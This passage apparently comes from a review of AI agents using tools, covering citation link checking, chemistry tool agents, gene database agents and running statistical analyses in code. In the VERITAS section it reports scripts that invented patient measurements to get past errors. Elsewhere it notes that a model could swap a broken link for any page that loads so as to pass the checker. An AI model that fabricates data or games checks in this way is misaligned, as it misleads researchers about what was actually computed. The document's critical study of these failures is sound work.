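Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds. They admit the rule counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which raises the estimate. They argue that other errors lower it by more, but their evidence for this is weak.

The main evidence is an audit of 600 links that urlhealth had labelled UNKNOWN. The team opened each one in an automated web browser and found that 89 per cent led to a live page or to a working site that blocked the visit. Because the other 11 per cent were dead, they conclude that leaving such links out makes their rates too low. But the survey left out only the links that returned code 403, and 99.7 per cent of those in the audit were not dead, so leaving them out can hardly have hidden many invented links. The survey counted the other kinds of UNKNOWN link as failures, sometimes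 wrongly, since 52 per cent of the audited links that had failed with a connection error were live or blocked.

Some invented addresses can get past urlhealth. Some sites return code 200 with a "not found" page when an address doesn't exist, which makes an invented address look live. If the archive has saved such a page, an invented address can also look stale. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

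Data from a later study can be used to estimate the error in the other direction. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gave the cited links a very similar set of labels. The conversation logs also show which links the search engine had returned, and the model cannot have invented those. Yet 3,387 of them were labelled "hallucinated", compared with only 95 links that had not come from a search. Another 2,722 links from searches had stopped working but had an archived copy. So of the 6,109 search results that no longer existed, the rule wrongly labelled 55 per cent as hallucinated. Amani and colleagues still describe these as hallucinations, which is hard to accept when a search engine supplied the links.

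If the archive missed as many pages in the survey by Rao and colleagues, link rot could explain every "invented" link from OpenAI Deep Research and the two Claude models. Gemini's agent would still have invented roughly 7 per cent of its links, because its 5.2 per cent of stale links implies only about another 6.5 per cent that were real but never archived. This calculation is rough, since the two studies cover different questions and kinds of page, but it suggests that 3 per cent is compatible with almost no invention and that 13 per cent is an overestimate.

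About 109 links from the four GPT models failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues infer that these models invent every address that fails. They may be right, because if the links had pointed to real pages that later vanished, the archive should have saved at least a few. But a fault in the lookup could also produce an exact zero for all four models. For example, if each address ended in a tracking tag, the program might have searched for a version that the archive had never saved.

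The same difficulty arises with a paper that Crossref doesn't list, where a failed lookup is a reason to look further, not proof of fabrication. It matters for measuring models or accusing authors, but less for repairing an answer, since the reader can't open the page whether or not it was fabricated.

### Letting the models check

For the correction experiment, Rao and colleagues gave 435 of the experts' questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 and Claude could call urlhealth and web search in the same turn, so they could test a link, read the label and look for a replacement before finishing. Google's interface did not allow both tools at once, so Gemini wrote a full answer first and checked its links in a second turn.

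In the table below, a broken link is one that urlhealth labelled DEAD or LIKELY_HALLUCINATED.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken links without urlhealth | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Broken links in final answers with urlhealth | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| All links proposed with urlhealth | 4,829 | 4,203 | 7,985 |
| – LIVE | 78.0% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| – DEAD | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
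| – LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| – UNKNOWN | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Average rounds of checking | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.1 has a higher rate of probably hallucinated links (1.8 per cent) than of broken links (0.6 per cent) because the lower rows count every link a model proposed, including those it dropped after a check. GPT-5.1 proposed about 116 links that urlhealth labelled DEAD or LIKELY_HALLUCINATED, and most of them never reached a reader.

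This doesn't fully account for Claude's figures. Of the links it proposed, 0.5 per cent were broken, compared with 0.8 per cent of those in its final answers. For both to be true, either Claude dropped more than a third of its links while keeping nearly all the broken ones, or the team counted the two figures differently.

The UNKNOWN links are a bigger qualification. The "after" figures do not count them as broken, although some of them are. In the browser audit, 8.5 per cent of Claude's UNKNOWN links were dead, as were 11 per cent of GPT-5.1's and 13.5 per cent of Gemini's. If the same shares hold here, roughly 2.5 per cent of all links in Claude's final answers were dead, 2.8 per cent in GPT-5.1's and 1.5 per cent in Gemini's. Those rates are still low, but not below 1 per cent. There is no sign that the models replaced broken links with ones the program couldn't test, since about 20 per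 cent of links were UNKNOWN before the models had the tool and about 18 per cent afterwards.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the end result. In the larger survey of the same experts' questions, 8.5 per cent of GPT-5.1's links failed under the harsher rule. The experiment's starting figure was nearly twice that, at 16.0 per cent, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of failure. The experiment used only a subset of the questions, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. GPT-5.1's 26-fold reduction depends on this starting figure, and Gemini's 79-fold reduction likewise depends on Gemini's starting figure.

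The team also did not check whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model can pass urlhealth's check by swapping a broken link for any page that loads, such as the home page of the right organisation. It would have been useful for experts to compare the original and corrected citations for even fifty of the questions.

### Having a tool and using it

The team first tried the experiment with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. It called urlhealth as instructed, received the labels and then proposed the flagged links again. Some questions went through as many as 14 rounds, and 48 links labelled as hallucinated remained at the end. In its final answers, 7.5 per cent of links were not live, compared with 0.6 per cent after the team switched to GPT-5.1. Rao and colleagues conclude that a model needs the competence to use a tool as well as access to it. They don't report how many of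 GPT-5-nano's links were broken without urlhealth, so the tool may have helped a little.

To find this problem, a developer has to compare the final answer with what the tool returned. A log of tool calls would not have been enough, because GPT-5-nano did make the calls.

The surrounding software already has the list of flagged links, so it could also delete them itself after the last round, whatever the model decides. Some claims would then have no source, but that is better than a link that leads nowhere, because the reader can see that the support is missing. Automatic deletion would be riskier for links labeled UNKNOWN, most of which work in an ordinary browser.

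Another option is to stop the model from writing addresses at all. Rao and colleagues suggest restricting citations to pages the system has visited. Teknium's *Grounded Citations* describes an add-on along these lines for the open-source Hermes Agent. A script keeps the list that matches each web address to a citation number. However, the model receives the add-on as written instructions, so a model like GPT-5-nano could presumably ignore those too. OpenScholar's version is stricter because its software supplies the references whatever the model does.

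### Newer models

Invented links seem rarer in models from 2026. Besides studying donated conversations, Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 everyday prompts to several current models.

| Model | Links cited | Labelled invented | Of these, returned by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 534 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 121 | 121 |
| Grok-4.3 | 4,406 | 6 | 5 |

The search engine had returned all but one of the 128 links labelled invented. These figures are not directly comparable with Rao and colleagues' 3 to 13 per cent, because the prompts were not research questions, none of the systems was a deep research agent, and Amani and colleagues consulted the archive only when a server reported that the page did not exist. Still, if a model takes nearly all its links from search results, a checker will mostly catch stale pages.

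In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research reports, which are closer to the original setting. They gave 14 models a web search tool and questions from two research benchmarks. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94.1 and 100 per cent of links worked, with GPT-5.4 at 100 per cent when rounded to one decimal place. Two of the three open models did worse, at 81 and 84 per cent, and all three often failed to produce a report with citations.

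Neither team gave the models a link checker, so these results update the survey but do not replicate the correction experiment. The newest model in either study is Grok-4.3, from May 2026.

### What a working link leaves open

A status code of 200 shows that a server returned a page, but not that the page supports the claim or is the one the model read. The site may have rewritten the page since then, or it may redirect old addresses to its home page.

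Unsupported claims are far more common than broken links. Essentially all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but a language model acting as judge found support for only 47.7 per cent of the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8 per cent. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support.

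More searching made the problem worse. As the team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92 per cent of links worked throughout, so a developer who monitored only link health would have missed the decline.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models, including only those whose pages they could download. A language model classified 30.6 per cent as misrepresenting the page and 27.1 per cent as relying on an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 misrepresented 42 per cent of its sources but chose unsuitable ones only 8 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku misrepresented 12 per cent and chose unsuitable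 ones 30 per cent of the time.

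## ChemToolAgent: chemistry software and databases as tools

Chemistry software can reject a bad answer and supply a good one, whereas a link checker such as urlhealth can only reject bad ones. This is because many questions about molecules have one exact answer that a database holds or a program can compute. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29 chemistry tools. Both models became far better at specialised tasks, such as naming a compound from its structure, and worse at most of the exam questions.

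### Why text models get molecules wrong

Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text in which letters stand for atoms and other symbols for bonds and branches. The solvent dimethyl sulphoxide (DMSO) is written CS(=O)C, which means a carbon, then a sulphur with a double-bonded oxygen branching off it, then another carbon. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen. Changing the S to a C gives acetone, a different solvent. Small errors matter just as much in systematic names, which follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), because one wrong number moves part of the molecule to another position.

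A model that predicts likely text can write a SMILES string that looks right but describes the wrong molecule. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 IUPAC names to convert without tools, 66 per cent of its SMILES strings were valid, but none was correct. A validity check alone would have missed most of these errors.

Predicting what a mixture of chemicals will produce is harder still, as is working backwards from a product to its ingredients, which chemists call *retrosynthesis*. Unlike a molecular formula, neither answer follows from a simple rule, so the tools for these tasks are themselves models trained on past reactions.

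### ChemCrow and its 14 tasks

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, the best-known early attempt to give a language model chemistry tools. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search, reaction planning and safety checks. It planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, then had IBM's robotic laboratory make them. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until it passed.

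Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, but a second copy of GPT-4 acting as judge preferred plain GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete. Plain GPT-4 did better on a few easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could recall the procedure from its training text.

Fourteen tasks are too few to show which kinds of questions benefit from tools. The team had also designed the tasks partly to test tool use, so they were unlikely to show whether tools hurt performance on questions that don't need them.

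### Looking up, computing and predicting

ChemToolAgent extends ChemCrow. Yu and colleagues improved six of ChemCrow's tools and wrote sixteen new ones. Some of the old tools had stopped working, and the team could repair them because ChemCrow's code is open. They also published their own code and offer the tools separately as a toolkit called ChemMCP.

The agent runs the usual tool-calling loop in three steps. In the *thought*, the model writes down the information it has and what is needed next. The *action* names a tool and its input, and the *observation* is the tool's result.

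The tools differ in how far the model can trust the result:

| What the tool does | Examples | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a record | PubChem, a public database of compounds; patent and price searches | The record is missing, mistaken or about something else |
| Computes an exact result | Python; RDKit, an open-source chemistry library that can derive a formula from a structure | The model supplies the wrong input |
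| Predicts | Neural networks for reaction products, toxicity and side effects | The output is wrong even though the input is right |

Some tools mix these functions. The tool that turns a structure into a name searches PubChem and another database, but it can also use a neural network called STOUT. Unless the output identifies its source, the agent can't tell a database record from a name STOUT predicted. The PubChem question-answering tool uses GPT-4o to summarise the relevant part of a record, so the observation can be wrong even when the record is correct. The AiExpert tool sends the question to the same language model that runs the agent, so it adds no outside evidence.

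### One question from start to finish

In one exam question, the agent had to find the ratio of the concentrations of two solvents, DMSO and acetonitrile, in a mixture. In a type of measurement called proton NMR, the mixture gave one line for each solvent, and acetonitrile's was three times as strong. A line's strength depends on both the concentration and the number of hydrogen atoms per molecule, so the agent needed the structures.

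It sent "Dimethylsulphoxide" to a tool called Name2SMILES, which returned CS(=O)C. From this the model worked out that DMSO has two CH₃ groups and so six hydrogens. It sent "Acetonitrile" to the same tool, received CC#N and counted three hydrogens. It then wrote

(6 × [DMSO]) / (3 × [acetonitrile]) = 1/3

The left side is twice the ratio of the concentrations, so the ratio is 1 to 6. The model wrote 1 to 9 and chose that option.

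Both lookups and the equation were correct. The model could have used Python for the last step, but it did the algebra itself and made a mistake. Nothing in the loop checks the reasoning between tool calls, so a log of this attempt would contain two successful calls followed by a wrong answer.

### Large gains on specialised tasks

For the specialised tasks, Yu and colleagues used 50 questions of each type. They also reported how well the leading specialised programs did without a language model.

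| Correct answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Specialised program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name to structure | 0% | 64% | 68% |
| Structure to IUPAC name | 0% | 70% | 54% |
| Structure to formula | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12% | 78% | 78% |
| Retrosynthesis | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| Predicting side effects | 44% | 70% | 70% |

On reactions and side effects, the agent scored exactly as well as the specialised programs. The language model evidently added no chemistry of its own; it chose the right program for each question and passed on the result. This is useful to a chemist who doesn't know the programs, but it also means the agent will make mistakes about as often as the programs do. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, the agent scored about the same, at 80 per cent on reaction products and 42 per cent on retrosynthesis.

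The agent did beat the specialised program at naming structures, perhaps because its tool could search databases as well as predict. With only 50 questions, though, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points. The retrosynthesis score may be too low, since chemists can often make a compound in several ways and the test accepts only the recorded one.

### Losses on general questions

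The general questions came from MMLU (high-school and college level), GPQA (graduate level), and SciBench (college problems that require calculation).

| Correct answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |

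Claude improved on SciBench, largely because it often ran its calculations in Python. Otherwise, tools made no difference or did harm.

The sets were small, so GPT-4o's losses come to about seven of 70 MMLU questions and six of 93 GPQA questions. The team had also removed MMLU questions that every model answered correctly in early trials, so the percentage gap would be smaller on an ordinary exam. The loss was still probably real for these models, since both scored lower on both sets and each result is an average of three runs. ChemCrow running on GPT-4o did even worse, with 43.3 per cent on MMLU.

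### Errors from the tool and errors from the model

A chemistry expert helped the team classify the GPT-4o agent's errors. Of 102 errors on specialised tasks, over 99 per cent were tool errors, mostly wrong predictions from neural networks. Of 64 errors on the MMLU questions (a count that evidently includes repeated runs), over 90 per cent were reasoning errors.

A tool's wrong prediction misleads an agent that faithfully follows its sources, just as a mistaken paper does. But a tool may return only a number, without the description of methods that a paper usually includes.

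Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding*, tested a neural network that estimates how strongly two molecules bind, and made their version available to agents over MCP. For neutral molecules, its average error was 1.37 kilocalories per mole, about as accurate as much slower quantum calculations. For charged molecules, the average error was between 8.5 and 22.9 kilocalories per mole, depending on the test set, and an error of only 1 or 2 can change which compound a laboratory decides to make.

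An agent could try to catch this by checking the result with a second tool, but the check is weak if the second tool takes its input from the first. When the team recalculated the binding energies of the charged molecules with a quantum method, the errors barely changed, because the recalculation started from the same badly arranged molecules. The results improved for two of the three test sets once the quantum method also rearranged the molecules.

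Lookups can fail too. In one ChemToolAgent question, the agent searched the web to find which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity (roughly, the least tendency to gain an electron). The search tool, which uses a language model to summarise what it finds, returned silicon, but the right answer is calcium.

Some errors attributed to tools may be faults in the benchmark. One question asked whether the drug paricalcitol is "classified as a hazardous substance with documented toxicity". The toxicity predictor gave a probability of 7.85 per cent, with a warning that the estimate might be inaccurate. The agent then checked PubChem, which lists the compound as fatal if swallowed, and answered yes. The benchmark's answer is no, so the expert counted this as an error caused by inconsistent tools. But the agent's answer seems right for the question as worded, and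 checking PubChem was sensible.

The reasoning errors were mostly small mistakes in a sound approach. One question was what remains after a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. Python correctly calculated that there were 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. The model wrote that this much rubidium needs only 0.00585 moles of bromine, but then wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

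In another case, the model gave Python the wrong calculation. The question concerned carbon atoms in a 600-megahertz NMR machine. The model multiplied by 600, but that is the frequency for hydrogen, and carbon responds at about a quarter of it. Python returned 30.72 kilohertz, about four times the correct value, and the model chose the matching answer option.

### Why tools might make a good answer worse

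Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The first is "cognitive load". The model has to understand the question, choose tools, format inputs and interpret results, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. The second is that tool results may be wrong or conflict with the model's internal knowledge.

At least for exam questions, their own error analysis counts against the second explanation, that bad tool results were the main cause. Only about a tenth of the MMLU errors came from tools. In one case, the agent used no tool, correctly ruled out an option, and then selected it.

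The first explanation fits better. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's score with tools from 70.0 to 82.9 per cent on MMLU, above the 78.6 per cent it scored with the examples but no tools. GPT-4o with tools rose to 75.7 per cent, below the 79.0 per cent it scored without tools. So part of the loss came from the models not knowing how to work in the loop. But the examples also demonstrated good chemical reasoning, so this result doesn't isolate the burden of using tools.

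In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tool use with school mathematics problems, most of which contained distracting sentences. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7 per cent right by reasoning alone. Writing in the format of a tool-using agent, without any tools, lowered its score to 86.8 per cent. The score was 48.8 per cent with a calculator that returned only a meaningless placeholder, and 76.6 per cent with a working calculator.

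The placeholder result probably exaggerates how much making calls lowers scores, since a useless reply could itself confuse a model. That problem doesn't affect the drop from 90.7 without a calculator to 76.6 with a working one. Even when the team replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2, but it lost less than one point on reading questions that require combining several facts. These results support the first explanation for tasks that a model can already do well alone, though the three models tested were small or fairly old, and none of the questions was about chemistry.

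### Newer models still need the tools

Reasoning models have improved at chemistry without tools, but not enough to replace specialised programs. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote correct IUPAC names for 10 per cent of the test structures at low reasoning effort and 29 per cent at high effort, while GPT-4o got none right. In *Chem-R* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro converted 33 per cent of names into the right structure and 1 per cent of structures into the right name, compared with 70 and 55 per cent for STOUT, a specialised program.

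Predicting chemical reactions remains difficult for at least some 2026 models. In *ChemDIRT* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna predicted the exact product about 6 per cent of the time and the exact ingredients about 3 per cent of the time. ChemDFM-R, a language model trained for chemistry, scored 68 and 50 per cent on the same tests.

Nobody appears to have repeated the MMLU and GPQA comparison with current reasoning models, so it isn't known whether the loss on general chemistry questions persists. In the closest chemistry test, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water and minerals, with and without PHREEQC, an open-source simulator. In the table, "gained" counts questions that a model got right only with the simulator, and "lost" counts those it got right only without it.

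| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 97 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 104 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 110 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 77 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 62 | 32 |

The last column is doubtful evidence for the team's conclusion that tools always make a model lose some answers it already had. Each question had four options, and always choosing the most common letter would have scored 31.5 per cent, so many of the right answers without the simulator were probably lucky guesses. The share lost is also close to each model's overall error rate with the simulator. Opus lost 17 per cent of the answers it had got right alone and was wrong on 16.5 per cent of all questions. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 44 and 46 per cent. Having answered a question correctly alone made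 little difference to whether a model got it right with the simulator, as one would expect if it had been guessing.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a weaker model, did get worse overall, falling from 38.5 to 23.5 per cent because it gave no answer to 150 questions. The simulator's reports can be very long, so the software showed only a table of contents and let the model open the sections it needed. Gemini used up its 24 steps before answering. When the software put the report directly into its context, cutting anything beyond 100,000 characters, Gemini scored 47 per cent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better this way, by 9.5 and 7.5 points, so the way a tool presents its output can matter as much as access to the tool.

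These questions all required a simulation, so they don't test whether tools distract a model that doesn't need them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) is a somewhat closer test, using science questions with images. All eleven of its models scored higher with tools, which corrected 708 answers and made 250 correct answers wrong. This suggests that tools no longer typically lower overall scores, but the evaluation didn't use chemistry exams.

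Current agents still fail about half the time on realistic research tasks. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 reasoning models 75 chemistry tools and 1,078 tasks, including planning syntheses and identifying compounds from measurements. Programs, not language models, graded the results. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1. Stronger models benefited more from the tools.

Agents often submitted chemically invalid results even when their tools had run without errors. For example, a quantum calculation can finish and return a plausible energy even if the agent has entered the wrong spin state, which describes how the molecule's electrons are arranged. The team also found errors in the source data. One large reaction database labelled the metal palladium as a solvent in thousands of entries, because software had extracted the labels from patents. An agent that looked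 up one of these entries would get the wrong label.

Models also don't always make the right number of tool calls. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 frequently made too few calls to solve a chemistry task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often made more than it needed.

### Gene databases: when the answer is a record

Many questions about genes are simpler for an agent because the answer is already in a database. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) lets programs query its records of genes and genetic variants. Its BLAST tool finds where a DNA sequence occurs in known genomes.

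In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught OpenAI's Codex model to use these services by putting examples in its prompt. When the model wrote a web address containing a query, followed by an arrow, the surrounding program paused the model, sent the query and pasted in the reply. GeneGPT averaged 0.83 on nine types of question from a test called GeneTuring, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's new Bing, which could search the web, and 0.12 for ChatGPT. Two worked examples were enough, but GeneGPT failed every task when given only written instructions. ChemToolAgent also benefited from examples.

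*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) expanded the test to 1,600 questions of 16 types and checked 48,000 answers by hand. When converting gene identifiers from the Ensembl database into standard gene symbols, GPT-4o was wrong 99 per cent of the time without tools and right 99 per cent of the time with web access. But web access hardly helped with SNPs (single-letter variations in DNA), probably because few web pages mention any particular one.

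The team therefore built SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to NCBI's services. It had the best overall score, but its results varied widely by task. The following table compares it with a newer system, GeneGenie (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, *GeneGenie*, 2026), run here on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GeneGenie's scores count only exact matches, while SeqSnap's also include partly correct answers.

| Task | SeqSnap | GeneGenie |
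|---|---|---|
| Find the gene associated with an SNP | 100% | 100% |
| Find an SNP's chromosome | 100% | 99% |
| Locate a DNA sequence in the human genome | 92% | 94% |
| Convert an Ensembl identifier to a gene symbol | 0% | 98% |
| Translate DNA into a protein sequence | 11% | 99% |
| Find the genes linked to a disease | 57% | 47% |
| Find a gene's chromosome | 36% | 36% |
| Decide whether a gene codes for a protein | 69% | 3% |

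SeqSnap probably scores low on conversion and translation because its connection to a large database supports only the queries that someone has set up. It sorts each question into a category and then calls the matching service. The system's description lists routes for aligning sequences, looking up SNPs and fetching DNA, but none for names or translation. GeneGenie searches a collection of gene names and translates DNA with an ordinary program, and it answers nearly all conversion and translation questions correctly.

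GeneGenie scored only 3 per cent on protein-coding genes, although the question has a yes-or-no answer and guessing should do much better. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous database entries and their own prompts. A mismatch in wording is another possible cause. The benchmark records the answers as "TRUE" and "NA", and Jin and colleagues converted "yes" and "no" to those terms before scoring GeneGPT, which then got every question of this type right.

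Exact matching probably also exaggerates the overall benefit of tools. Across six models, GeneGenie answered between 952 and 1,158 of the 1,600 questions correctly, while the best model without tools answered 253. GeneGenie had detailed instructions on how to format its answers, but the models without tools received only the question, so they may have lost points for correct answers written as full sentences. Two language models acting as judges, which could allow for such differences, still rated the answers with tools more than four points higher on a ten-point scale, so the improvement is real.

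Some of the remaining errors come from the lookup. Jin and colleagues found that when GeneGPT failed to find a gene's official name or chromosome, it had usually sent the right query but received a reply that didn't contain the answer. Others occur when the model uses the result. When asked for the official symbol of a gene with several names, GeneGenie sometimes copied the name in the question instead of the official one its tool had returned.

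## Running the analysis in code instead of describing it

Databases don't contain results for measurements that a research group has just made, so someone has to analyse the data. A language model can write a plausible result without any analysis, or it can write a script, run it with a tool call and report the output. Running a script bases the result on the data, but the script may still calculate the wrong thing.

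### One result, asserted and computed

Suppose six sleepless volunteers take a reaction test without caffeine and then with it. These are their times in milliseconds:

| Volunteer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without caffeine | 250 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 340 | 370 |
| With caffeine | 238 | 235 | 280 | 269 | 318 | 334 |

A model that only reads the table might write that caffeine shortened reaction times by an average of 28 milliseconds (p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if caffeine had no effect. Both numbers look reasonable but are wrong, and no program calculated them.

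With a Python interpreter, the model can load the two rows and call a function from SciPy, an open-source library for scientific computing:

`scipy.stats.ttest_rel(without, with_caffeine)`

The output is t = 4.93 and p = 0.004, and another line of code gives the average difference, 31 milliseconds. The log contains the data, the commands and the output, so anyone can rerun the analysis and get the same numbers.

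This function suits the experiment because it compares each volunteer's two times. A similar function, `ttest_ind`, assumes that the two rows come from different people. It runs on the same numbers without an error and gives p = 0.23, which most researchers would report as no significant effect. The log would accurately record that result, even though it came from the wrong test for this experiment.

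### VERITAS: from a hypothesis to a log

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about medical scans by running the analysis in code. A user types a hypothesis in ordinary English, and the system plans the study, measures the scans, runs the statistics and gives a verdict. The researchers released the system's code.

Three agents do most of the work. Their instructions cast them as a principal investigator, an imaging specialist and a statistician. One of the test hypotheses was that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart, have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people. (The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.)

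The agents first agree on a plan that names the groups, the part of the heart to measure and the statistical test. A program checks the plan against the dataset. If the dataset lacks the necessary data, such as blood pressure readings for a hypothesis about blood pressure, the run should end there.

A separate neural network then outlines the heart chamber on each scan. The statistician agent writes a script that turns the outlines into volumes, calculates each person's ejection fraction and runs the test. In this example, the average was 18.6 per cent in 30 patients and 61.2 per cent in 30 healthy people (p = 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹). The agents then discuss the output and answer yes, no or inconclusive.

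When a script crashes or leaves out a required result, the software returns the error to the agent, which revises the script and can make up to eight attempts per round. A fourth agent, the Critic, comments on the code, but it seems to add little. With small open-weight models, verdicts were slightly more accurate without it (73.2 per cent against 71.4). When the team let the Critic comment on the planning and interpretation as well, the results got worse, partly because it objected to feasible studies. The interpreter's error messages are probably more useful feedback than another model's comments.

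A model can also get past an error by inventing data. Stoffl and colleagues found scripts that generated artificial measurements in 10.9 per cent of analyses by the open-weight version and 3.6 per cent of those by the version using GPT-5.2. VERITAS can detect many of these scripts because they are supposed to access the data only through a fixed set of functions. Without that rule, a log could contain a real computation run on invented patient data.

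### Labelling the strength of evidence

After each run, a program labels the evidence using only the script's statistical output. The agents never see this label, so a researcher can compare it with the agents' verdict.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p is below 0.05 and the effect has the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p is below 0.05 and the effect has the opposite direction, or p is at least 0.05 and power is at least 80% |
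| Underpowered | p is at least 0.05 and power is below 80% |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

*Power* is the probability that a study of a given size will detect an effect of a chosen minimum size. A test of one brain tumour hypothesis compared 13 patients who had a particular genetic change with 86 who did not. Power was only 38 per cent, so the lack of a significant difference was weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the correct label was "underpowered". A system that could only answer "true" or "false" would probably have called the hypothesis false.

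The labels are partly subjective because a person chooses the minimum effect. With 30 patients in each group, as in the heart example, power is 48 per cent for a medium-sized effect and 86 per cent for a large one. The same non-significant result would therefore be labelled "underpowered" if the chosen minimum were medium and "refuted" if it were large. "Refuted" is also a strong word for a study with 80 per cent power, which misses a real effect of the chosen size one time in five. The "supported" label does not depend on the size of the effect, so a trivial difference would receive it if the groups were large enough.

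### How much the code helped

The team tested VERITAS on 64 hypotheses, with ten runs each, using heart scans from 150 people and brain scans from 501 people with tumours. The table covers the 59 testable hypotheses and is based on the most common answer across each one's ten runs. Each cell gives the share of correct verdicts, then the share of correct evidence labels.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Open-weight models |
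|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given group summaries | 55.9% / – | 55.9% / – |
| One script, given a table of measurements | 69.5% / 69.5% | 62.7% / 61.0% |
| One script that also takes the measurements | 76.3% / 61.0% | 59.3% / 40.7% |
| The same, with up to three rounds | 74.6% / 64.4% | 66.1% / 52.5% |
| One model following VERITAS's steps | 61.0% / 59.3% | 61.0% / 57.6% |
| VERITAS | 81.4% / 76.3% | 71.2% / 67.8% |

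VERITAS has the best score in every column, but its lead in verdicts is narrow. With GPT-5.2 it got 48 of the 59 right, compared with 45 for a single script. The verdict scores also leave out runs that never finished. If those count as wrong, 75.6 per cent of VERITAS's individual runs with GPT-5.2 reached the right verdict, slightly below the 76.6 per cent for one model with three rounds. With open-weight models, VERITAS is clearly behind, with 58.8 per cent compared with 66.0. Its lead in evidence labels is more convincing, because that score includes the unfinished runs.

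Stoffl and colleagues conclude from the first row that running code is essential, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The model alone received only group summaries, which aren't enough to answer a question about survival or correlation. On the heart scans, where most hypotheses simply compared two groups, GPT-5.2 reached the right verdict in 85.2 per cent of runs from the summaries and 84.1 per cent with a script and a table of measurements. The whole gain came from the brain scans, where the score rose from 27.7 to 57.7 per cent.

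The results on the five hardest hypotheses are a stronger reason to require code. These hypotheses needed analyses with several variables, such as testing whether older patients die sooner after adjusting for treatment. Single models reached the right verdict in up to 92 per cent of runs, but none of those runs produced a correct evidence label. The answers were presumably in the models' training data, since most of the test hypotheses were well-established medical findings. VERITAS had the same problem to a lesser degree. With GPT-5.2, its usual verdict was right on all five hypotheses, but the evidence label based on its statistics was usually right on only one. A verdict recalled from training would be no use for a new hypothesis, because the training data wouldn't contain the answer.

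### Scripts that run and answer the wrong question

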